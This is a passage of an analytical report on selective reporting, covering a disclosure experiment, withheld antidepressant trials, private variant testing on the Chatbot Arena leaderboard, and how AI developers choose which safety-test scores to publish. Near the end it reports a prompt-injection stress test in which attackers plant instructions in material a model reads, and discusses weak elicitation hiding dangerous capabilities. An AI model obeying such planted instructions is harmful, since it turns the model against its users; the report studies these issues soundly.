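The usual remedy for concealment is to require disclosure, which in this experiment would mean requiring senders to fill all K slots. With ten or fifty balls, this rule would change almost nothing, because senders already filled 95% to 100% of the slots and could still choose which balls to put in them.

When K equals N, the rule removes all of the sender's discretion, but its benefit is surprisingly small. Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for the version with one ball and one slot. Without the rule, simulated informativeness is 0.32, close to the 0.31 in the real data. If senders have to show the ball and receivers read it as they did before, informativeness stays at 0.32. If receivers also read the ball correctly on average, because they no longer have to interpret silence, informativeness rises to 0.34.

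The gain is small because the rule also stops deception-averse senders from withholding misleading evidence. They were 18% of senders in this version, and some of them hid a good ball when it came from a yellow urn. An attentive receiver can learn from a sender's choice to show nothing, but the rule would force these senders to show the ball and mislead the receiver against their own wishes. For an ideal receiver, the rule would lower informativeness by about 0.02 with one ball and 0.04 with three. The rule would perform better if fewer senders were averse to deception.

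This drawback arises because the sender knows the urn's color but can't state it. A company that had good test results but privately believed its product was bad could disclose that belief in writing. Farina and colleagues rule out such statements, so their simulation is weak evidence against disclosure duties in general, but much stronger evidence that a duty to publish a fixed number of results does little about selection.

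### Outside the laboratory

Unlike most readers, receivers in these experiments knew how the selection worked. In an appendix, Farina and colleagues extend the theory to an N that only the sender knows, and find that their main predictions survive in a simple case with two grades and one slot. That result doesn't show whether people would follow the predictions. A reader who doesn't know N has to realize without prompting that results are missing, and then estimate how many. If Enke is right that people often don't think of hidden numbers even after the instructions have described them, neglect is likely to be worse when nothing on the page mentions them. A reader who is suspicious of everyone could instead correct too much.

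The receivers in New York were students, playing for about $30 in a 75-minute session. Regulators and professional investors have more training, more time and more to lose. They may also have seen many senders' records and know roughly how many tests are normal. But the experimental task was far simpler than reading a technical report, and Enke's results suggest that people think less about what is missing when the visible material is difficult. None of these experiments tested experts on material from their own field, so the size of experts' error is unknown.

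Senders also could not build reputations, because partners changed at random every round. A receiver who had been misled could not avoid that sender afterward or warn others. A company that publishes repeatedly may have more reason for restraint if outsiders can eventually learn what it omitted. Otherwise, a long run of excellent selected results may only improve its reputation.

The deception-averse minority may not carry over to companies either. Each student in the sender's role decided alone and knew the true color. At the average payoffs given above, being candid cost a student only about $5 to $10 over a session. In a company, the people who choose which results to publish may not know the truth, and the sums at stake are larger. Much of the information that survived at N = 50 depended on the students who were averse to deception. Without them, an A picked from fifty balls would have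 carried almost no information, and a receiver who still put the chance of a red urn at 64% would have been wrong by the full 14 points.

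## What did medicine find when withheld trials were recovered?

In the New York experiment, the researchers could measure selection because they had a record of every ball the senders held. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar record for drug trials, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must submit its results, good and bad, to the agency.

The company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support its application. For each trial it submits a protocol, which states in advance how it will collect and analyze the data and names a primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial counts as a success. Afterward the company must report the results of the planned analysis and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check those results. Anyone who obtains the FDA's reviews can therefore compare the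 results published in medical journals with the full set.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, made this comparison for twelve antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA's reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched the literature for an article matching each trial. If they found none, they asked the company, sending a certified letter as a last resort.

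The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, three appeared as unfavorable results, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and 22 did not appear at all. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

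The FDA agreed with 37 of the 48 articles that reported a success (77%). Of the 23 trials missing from the journals, only one had succeeded (4%). A reader with a list of all 74 trials could therefore have assumed that an unpublished trial had failed, as investors in Shin's model do with undisclosed results when managers are well informed. Readers who had only the journals could not make this inference because they could not see which trials were missing.

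The size of the drugs' benefit was less distorted than the success rate. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit by effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo divided by the standard deviation among patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. If scores follow a bell curve, a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on placebo 59% of the time with an effect size of 0.31, and 61% of the time with 0.41.

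Missing trials explain only part of the inflation. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached the journals had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for the unpublished trials. Leaving out the unpublished trials accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation. The remaining 0.04 arose because articles reported larger effects than the FDA had found in the same trials.

The inflation ranged from 11% to 69%, depending on the drug, so a reader could not have corrected for it by taking a quarter off every published figure. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* notes that no trials of fluoxetine were missing, while 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials were. Selection could also change which drug looked better. Escitalopram had a larger effect than sertraline in the FDA's data (0.31 to 0.26), but sertraline had the larger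 effect in the journals (0.42 to 0.36). A uniform discount would not have corrected this reversal, though differences this small may be due to chance.

When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, every drug did better than placebo, so the hidden failures did not mean that the drugs were useless. A trial counts as positive if its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. If a drug has a true effect of 0.31, a trial with 75 patients on the drug and 75 on placebo will reach significance about 48% of the time. The typical trial was about that size, so a modestly effective drug would fail in roughly half its trials, much as these drugs did.

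Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavorable trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted some trials published in that form as unpublished.

### Newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The table compares the two groups.

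| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive trials published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials published as unfavorable | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Other trials published as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Other trials unpublished | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 2022 paper counts the older unfavorable trials slightly differently, with 4 of 37 openly published.)

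Companies and journals were more open about failures than before, and the inflation fell by half. It disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. That calculation makes the journals look better than they were, though, because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so restricting the data to them removes many of the failures that could have gone unreported.

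The sample of four drugs is also small. All the inflation came from vilazodone and desvenlafaxine, and the researchers found no selective reporting for the other two, so a different decision by one or two companies would have changed the result considerably.

### Trials, outcomes and analyses

Of the seven trials of vilazodone, the two positive ones appeared in journals and the five negative ones did not. The published effect size was 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's data, even though the FDA figure excludes one of the five unpublished trials because of the doses it used.

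A company can also publish a trial but change which outcome it presents as the main result, which is called outcome switching. Researchers usually measure many outcomes in a trial, so anyone who picks the main one after seeing the data is choosing from N results. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favor on any single outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%, and with twenty it is 40%. Outcomes within a trial tend to be correlated, so the real increase is smaller.

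All 11 articles in the 2008 study that presented unfavorable trials as positive featured a significant result instead of the nonsignificant result on the primary outcome. Two of the articles mentioned the primary outcome in a less prominent place, and nine left it out.

Finally, researchers can keep the trial and the outcome but choose a favorable way to analyze the data. Two desvenlafaxine trials each failed on the primary analysis and were published only in a single article that pooled them and reported a significant benefit. Pooling alone would not have produced this result, since Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's results for the two trials and got an effect of 0.10, which could easily be chance. The article also handled patients who had dropped out with a different statistical method from the one the company had told the FDA would decide whether the trials succeeded. The new method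 was not necessarily worse. The results of the separate trials began on the fifth page of the article's results section.

The choice of outcome definition can make a large difference to a trial's result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 if a treatment makes no difference, ranged from 0.23, which suggests a large benefit, to 0.94, which suggests almost none. The reanalysis did not show that the original researchers had chosen their definition because of the result it gave.

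### Registration and the duty to post results

Ordinary readers rarely saw the FDA's file. Registration, the public recording of a trial before its result is known, gives everyone a similar list. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

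A US law of 2007 then required sponsors to register many trials and post the results in the registry, whether or not a journal published them. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within a year of its primary completion date. The law does not cover phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest, or behavioral studies. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, it does not apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry.

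The list of newer antidepressant trials suggests that registration made failures harder to hide. Turner and colleagues give registry numbers for eight of the fifteen unfavorable trials. Journals published all eight, although two appeared only in the pooled desvenlafaxine article. Journals published one of the seven trials without a registry number, but five of those seven were vilazodone trials, so the contrast may largely reflect one drug's history. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the general improvement, but that lawsuits and publicity might have caused much of it anyway.

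### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

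Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier researchers had more freedom to pick a successful outcome to report. In 12 of the 25 later trials, an outcome other than the primary one showed a significant cardiovascular benefit. If researchers had been free to feature those results, roughly half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Other things changed around 2000 as well, and Kaplan and Irvin examine several rival explanations:

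- Later trials might have compared treatments with effective drugs, which are harder to beat than a placebo. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- Companies might have withdrawn their support. In fact, 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or free drugs.
- Researchers might have run out of promising new drugs. Nearly all the trials, however, tested treatments that others had already studied.
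- Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for any new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the fall.
- The institute became more involved in designing and running trials. It took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones, while researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves.

Unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin found no main article for 10 of the trials they traced. Even if all 10 were failures from before 2000, the success rate for that period would still be 17 out of 40, or 43%.

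Among the trials in their lists whose primary outcome included deaths or events such as strokes, 7 of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. The drop therefore doesn't seem to be due only to many earlier trials having measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a treatment can change more easily than it can prevent deaths.

Timing is a bigger problem for the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Their researchers registered before publishing, but often when the trials were well under way, and some may have fixed their primary outcome long before they registered it. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the effect of registration can't be distinguished from the effect of anything else that changed at the same time.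 Kaplan and Irvin say they have not shown a causal effect.

### How many sponsors comply

In April 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be required to post results had posted none. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The agency's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results, but the 29.6% figure does not show how the missing trials turned out. Some of the trials also had public funding.

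The legal duty to post results does seem to increase reporting. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined completed trials of one class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered (89%), but for only 177 of the other 687 (26%). However, the two groups differ in other ways, and company-funded trials were much more likely to have posted results than others.

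Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. The FDA still sends few formal notices, including two to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

### Outcome switching after registration

Registration has been less successful against outcome switching. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* checked 559 published trials against trial registries. Four trials had no entry, researchers had registered 92 only after the trial was over, and 74 had entries that did not state a clear primary outcome. In 130 of the remaining 389 trials (33%), at least one primary outcome in the article differed from the registered one. The most common change was to drop the registered outcome or no longer label it as primary.

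Other counts are similar. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found changes in 31% of trials, and *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier studies, reports a median of 31%. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports 27% for stomach, bowel and liver trials. These studies examine different fields and define a change slightly differently, but they give little sign that switching has become rare.

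Researchers sometimes have good scientific reasons to change an outcome, as Prieto and colleagues point out, so a change alone does not prove bias. The direction of the changes is more suspicious. In one set of trials from prominent journals, 54 of the 82 changes that could be assessed (66%) favored a significant result, as did 19 of 23 in the 2009 study. Trials with changed outcomes also reported larger effects than other trials.

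A registry entry does not prevent a switch, but readers can detect one by comparing the entry with the article. Many reviewers and editors evidently don't make this comparison.

### What made the comparison possible

Turner and colleagues relied on a regulator that already held the results, because nobody could have reconstructed the missing trials from the journals alone. A common way to detect missing trials is to plot each published trial's effect against its size and look for a shortage of small trials with poor results, which suggests that some are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias* reports that such plots looked normal for the antidepressants. The method depends on small trials being the ones that go missing, but the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients.

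Both antidepressant studies used FDA files on drugs the agency had approved, so they don't cover drugs it rejected. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that the agency has since released part of its record on rejections, publishing more than 200 letters in July 2025 that explained its refusals. Both studies also examined only whether the drugs worked, and selective reporting may be more or less severe for side effects.

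Naming the primary outcome in advance mattered as much as the file. The 11 articles that presented failed trials as successes each reported a real result from a real trial. The FDA could call those trials unsuccessful only because the companies had committed beforehand to a different measurement.

The trials could be counted because each had a protocol, a number and a group of patients, and running another took months and a great deal of money. Software tests often lack such clear boundaries. If a developer rewords a question and runs an AI model through the same test again, it is unclear whether that counts as one test or two. This ambiguity is an obstacle for any plan to register AI tests.

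## How much did private testing raise scores on an AI leaderboard?

Tests are easier to count on a public leaderboard for AI models than inside a company, because each version of a model gets its own label and its own votes. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began as a university project in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By April 2025, investors were using the scores to judge billions of dollars of investment, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025).

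Arena calculates the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives each model a strength β and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(βj − βi))

Arena finds the model strengths that best fit the votes and rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

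The leading models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. Neighbors in the top twenty are therefore about 3 points apart on average, so a dozen undeserved points could lift a model by four places.

A developer usually has several candidate versions of a model before release. Arena lets the developer enter them under code names and see their scores, but the public leaderboard shows only the version the developer releases. Here N is the number of versions tested, and K, the number shown, is 1. Readers don't know N.

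### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the board using records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena removes private variants from the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them separately. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

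"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants on the main board to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. It also attributed 16 variants to Meta on the board for questions about images.

These counts are approximate because they depend on what the models said about themselves. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, so the researchers had to reassign them. Four of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on only one or two answers. The researchers also found 14 private models they could not identify.

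According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a later release of the scoring software, lists a Llama 4 Maverick entry labeled "experimental". Singh and colleagues complain that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. They never saw the other private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can calculate how much Meta gained.

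Both sides of the dispute that followed have a commercial interest. Eight of the study's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, according to its *FAQ*.

The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favored a few companies, and found no private variants from academic labs. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised that a future policy would state that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that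 the existing one did not.

### How much luck adds

Suppose first that all the variants are equally good. Their scores will still differ because each is based on a limited number of votes. When a model faces opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its score is about 347 ÷ √n points, where n is the number of votes. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

If the noise is normal, the best of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The table gives this error for other numbers of variants and converts it into points.

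| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each | After 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 12 | 6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The amount that luck adds to the best score grows by less than half when the number of variants rises from 10 to 50, but it grows substantially when each variant receives fewer votes. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, luck alone would have raised the best score by about 13 points with 3,000 votes per variant, or 22 points with 1,000.

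A gain of 13 points is small, raising the chance of winning a vote from 50% to 52%, but it can decide a ranking. Suppose a rival has a single model that is truly 10 points better than any of a developer's models, and every model has 3,000 votes. With one variant, the developer would finish ahead of the rival 13% of the time. If it tested 27 equally good variants and published the best score, that would rise to about 65%.

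### When one variant really is better

In practice, variants usually differ in quality, and the highest score then reflects both skill and luck. If true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation T, and the standard error is S, the selected score exceeds the average variant's true score by

M × √(T² + S²)

where M is the multiplier from the table above. A fraction T² ÷ (T² + S²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck. The next table shows the split for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

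| Spread of true scores (T) | Total gain | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

As the variants differ more, the total gain rises but the part due to luck shrinks. When true differences are large compared with the noise, the highest-scoring variant is usually one of the best.

Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as selection bias. In their appendix, they estimate it at about 56 points for 50 variants with a spread of 20, and say it would remain even with unlimited votes. The estimate is somewhat high because their approximate multiplier, √(2 ln N), is 24% above the exact value when N is 50. The exact gain is 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck.

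Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair reply for readers who want to know how good the released model is, because a score that is 43 points higher is not inflated if the model is 43 points better. The reply is weaker for readers who use the ranking to compare companies, because a company that tested 50 variants may rank above an equally skilled one that tested only one.

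### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling Arena they were identical. They also submitted two different candidate versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| 8B, one copy | 1052 |
| 8B, identical copy | 1069 |
| 32B, one version | 1059 |
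| 32B, different version | 1097 |

Four other models ranked between the identical copies, and nine ranked between the two different versions. Arena replied that the identical copies scored 1054, with a margin of 18 to 22 points, and 1069, with a margin of 27 points. Because these ranges overlapped, Arena attributed the gap to ordinary noise.

Arena is right about the noise. If these are 95% ranges, the scores have standard errors of about 10 and 14 points, close to the 11 points that the formula gives for 1,000 votes. Two identical models would then score at least 17 points apart about one time in three. But this doesn't refute the argument by Singh and colleagues that a developer can benefit from such noise by keeping the higher score. Their example does overstate the typical gain, because 17 points is the gap between the higher and lower scores. The higher of two scores should on average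 beat a single submission by only 6 or 7 points.

Noise is less likely to explain the gap between the two different versions. If each score was also based on about 1,000 votes, two equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 1.5% of the time. The difference is probably real, and a developer that released the higher-scoring version would mostly be releasing a better model. However, Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of what the models obtained. If that means they picked these two scores from a larger set, the evidence for a real difference is weaker.

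Published ranges can mislead even when nobody tests in private. Each range applies to one model on its own, but the model at the top of a list is there partly because random error raised its score. *The Leaderboard Lottery* examined this problem with data modeled on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the researchers redrew the test questions, the reported winner was actually the best model at most 58% of the time. They found the same instability in a simulation of Chatbot Arena.

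### The claim of 100 points and the claim of 11

The most disputed number came from a simulation. Singh and colleagues drew true scores for up to 50 variants from a normal distribution centered on 1200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 runs for each number of variants. In the main text of their revised version, they report that ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points. In an appendix to the same version, they report a gain of 50 points for 20 variants from the same simulation. In its note, Arena quotes the claim as 100 points for 20 variants.

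The first two figures cannot both be right, since the gain must rise with the number of variants. The researchers don't state the spread they used, but the formula gives the spread each claim would require. A gain of 100 points from ten variants needs a spread of 65 points. Two randomly chosen variants would then typically differ by 73 points, more than the gap between the first and twentieth models on the leaderboard in 2026. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants needs a spread of 27 points and a typical difference of 30. Cohere's two versions scored 38 points apart, so the smaller claim is plausible for a developer with varied candidates, though one pair of models is weak evidence. Most of those 50 points would be real improvement.

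Arena is therefore right that the researchers chose the variance arbitrarily, and its objection applies to both figures. In their conference slides, Singh and colleagues kept the live tests and a simulation of two competing developers, but did not mention the 100-point or 50-point figures.

Arena simulated identical variants based on real Arena data and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives 14 points for the same case, and the appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7. Ties could explain why Arena's figure is lower. If a tie counts as half a win, it adds less noise than a clear win or loss, and if a third of votes were ties, the formula's result would fall to about 12 points.

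The two sides were never more than about 7 points apart on the effect of luck alone. The difference between 11 and 100 points arose mostly because Arena assumed identical variants and Singh and colleagues assumed very different ones. Arena calls an 11-point boost minimal, which is reasonable as a statement about quality, but near the top of the board, where places are about 3 points apart, it raises a model three or four places.

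### Testing again after the choice

Arena also argues that the bias disappears because visitors keep voting on a model after its release. The argument is sound, because votes cast after the developer chose a variant could not have influenced that choice, so they measure the variant as fairly as if it had been the only one tested.

How quickly the winner's luck fades depends on whether Arena keeps the earlier votes. If it combines old and new votes, the luck shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. With 27 equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner's score starts 13 points too high. It is still 7.6 points too high after 2,000 new votes, 2.9 after 10,000, and about 1 after 30,000. If Arena used only the new votes, the luck would disappear immediately, but the score would be less precise at first, with a standard error of 7.8 points after 2,000 votes.

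Retesting works without knowing N, unlike the corrections in the theory of selective disclosure, because a score based only on fresh votes has no selection bias to subtract. Arena can retest because it runs the test itself and has a steady supply of new voters. A developer reporting its own safety tests does not provide these conditions.

Arena's first plan, in its 2025 reply, was to label a model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. If a developer had tested exactly ten, its score would not have carried the label, even though luck could have raised it by 10 to 17 points.

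The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, no longer include that threshold. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough, or whether Arena discards the earlier votes. An anonymous test can end with as few as 1,000 votes, so luck may affect a preliminary score more than the examples with 3,000 votes suggest.

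The policy also addresses the complaint about mismatched versions. A developer that offers a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

### What fresh votes leave hidden

Developers may still test several variants in private. Arena gives the developer the results without publishing them, and the developer can withdraw a variant before its test is complete, so the public doesn't learn how many variants were tried or how the rejected ones scored. If a model is publicly available, nobody can stop its test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

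This matters little to someone choosing between released models once enough fresh votes are in, but it matters more to someone who treats the Arena score as a measure of general quality. A variant can win because it is better at everything or because it has a style that Arena's voters like. Fresh votes come from the same kind of voter, so they don't distinguish between the two advantages. In the example with a spread of 10 points, choosing among 27 variants brings a real improvement of 17 points on Arena. If half the variance among the variants came from qualities that appeal only to Arena's voters, about 8 of those points would not carry over outside Arena.

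Singh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that gains can be this narrow. They trained three versions of a small model on data with different proportions from Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. These two versions scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, at 66.5% and 65.9%. Arena objects that an AI model, not human voters, judged the 500 prompts. The experiment also tested training on Arena data rather than choosing among finished variants, but the two are connected because private variants also bring in data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of Arena prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

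Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many each developer can test at once, for example to three. Publication would show how many variants a developer tested, but it wouldn't stop the developer from gaining by luck. Hays and colleagues studied a leaderboard on which every entry is public, and proved that a developer can still improve its chance of ranking first by submitting copies of a model that might win, because each copy gets another chance at a lucky score. In simulations based on Arena data, one or a few copies raised some models' ranks substantially.

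Hays and colleagues propose making each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models that are out of order all receive the lowest score among them. Suppose a developer submits identical copies A and B and ranks A first. A keeps its score if it gets more support from voters, and both copies receive A's score if B gets more. The developer's best result is A's score either way, so B adds nothing. Copies can still change the scores slightly by giving the other models a new opponent, but they prove that this effect shrinks as votes accumulate.

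The rule can hurt a developer that honestly misjudges its models, since a strong variant it ranks too low can lose points. In the simulations, the overall ranking still became more accurate when developers made such mistakes. But the rule covers only models entered for ranking, so a developer that could first test its variants in private would already know which one to put first.

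## Which safety tests and risk analyses do AI developers publish?

A developer's internal safety tests are harder to count than the variants on Arena. Outsiders learn about them mainly from system cards, where developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, and from risk reports, where developers use the results to judge how dangerous a model is. To estimate what these documents leave out, a reader first has to decide what counts as one result.

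### What N means for a frontier model

Scores on the same test vary with the model version, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts and how the answers are marked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, has examples of each.

Developers save many checkpoints, or snapshots, of a model during training. They may also train a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, where 1 is perfect, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI put the higher figure in its table.

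The number of attempts matters at least as much. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether attackers could hijack Astra by planting instructions in material it reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts could correspond to as little as 0.6% per attempt. Reporting only the per-attempt rate would then be accurate but would make Astra look much safer.

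The grading method can also change a score. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, Astra scored 68.2 before OpenAI adjusted for the length of its answers and 64.7 afterward. For a test of finding software flaws, OpenAI replaced the public grading program with one that uses another AI agent, because it decided that the public program often misjudged the cause of a crash.

Three checkpoints, four combinations of prompts and tools, and two marking schemes give 24 possible scores on a single test. Picking the best of them gains a developer less than picking the best of 24 independent results, because closely related models are answering the same questions. But all 24 scores are true, and a developer could give a respectable reason for reporting many of them.

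### When the favorable result is a low score

Drug companies and leaderboard entrants want high scores, but a developer that wants to show its model can't help anyone build a weapon wants a low one. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did little elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out what a model can do.

Suppose half of all models are dangerous and the set-ups are independent. With strong elicitation, a dangerous model scores below the danger threshold in 40% of set-ups, and a safe model does in 95%. With weak elicitation, the figures are 90% for a dangerous model and 99% for a safe one. The table shows how sure a reader should be that the model is safe after seeing a score below the threshold.

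| Score the developer publishes | Safe model is below threshold | Dangerous model is below threshold | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set-up, strong elicitation | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| One set-up, weak elicitation | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Lowest of five strong set-ups | Over 99% | 92% | 52% |
| Highest of five strong set-ups | 77% | 1% | 99% |

A reader learns as little from a test with weak elicitation as from the lowest score of five strong set-ups, but weak elicitation leaves no unpublished results. A rule requiring developers to publish every test they ran would therefore reveal the four missing scores in the third row but change nothing in the second, where the developer published everything it had. That developer gains by not finding out what stronger set-ups would show, like the sender in Escudé's model of secret investigation.

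OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports a large elicitation effect on a test where the developer wanted a high score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI examined the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them, the same model scored 38.3%.

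OpenAI investigated because the score was disappointing. A low score on a weapons test is what a developer hopes for, so it may prompt less investigation, and elicitation could end up weaker on exactly those tests without anyone intending it. That is an inference from incentives, and some of OpenAI's own practice counts against it. Astra refuses many questions about biology, which lowers its scores. OpenAI therefore published a second set of scores that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

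| Test of laboratory knowledge | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions about things people mostly learn by doing the work. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.3%), or 54 if refusals and partial answers count as correct. A reader who saw only the 63.3% would conclude that Astra fell short of the expert threshold, but OpenAI treats it as having passed. The company also describes its results as a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompting or further training.

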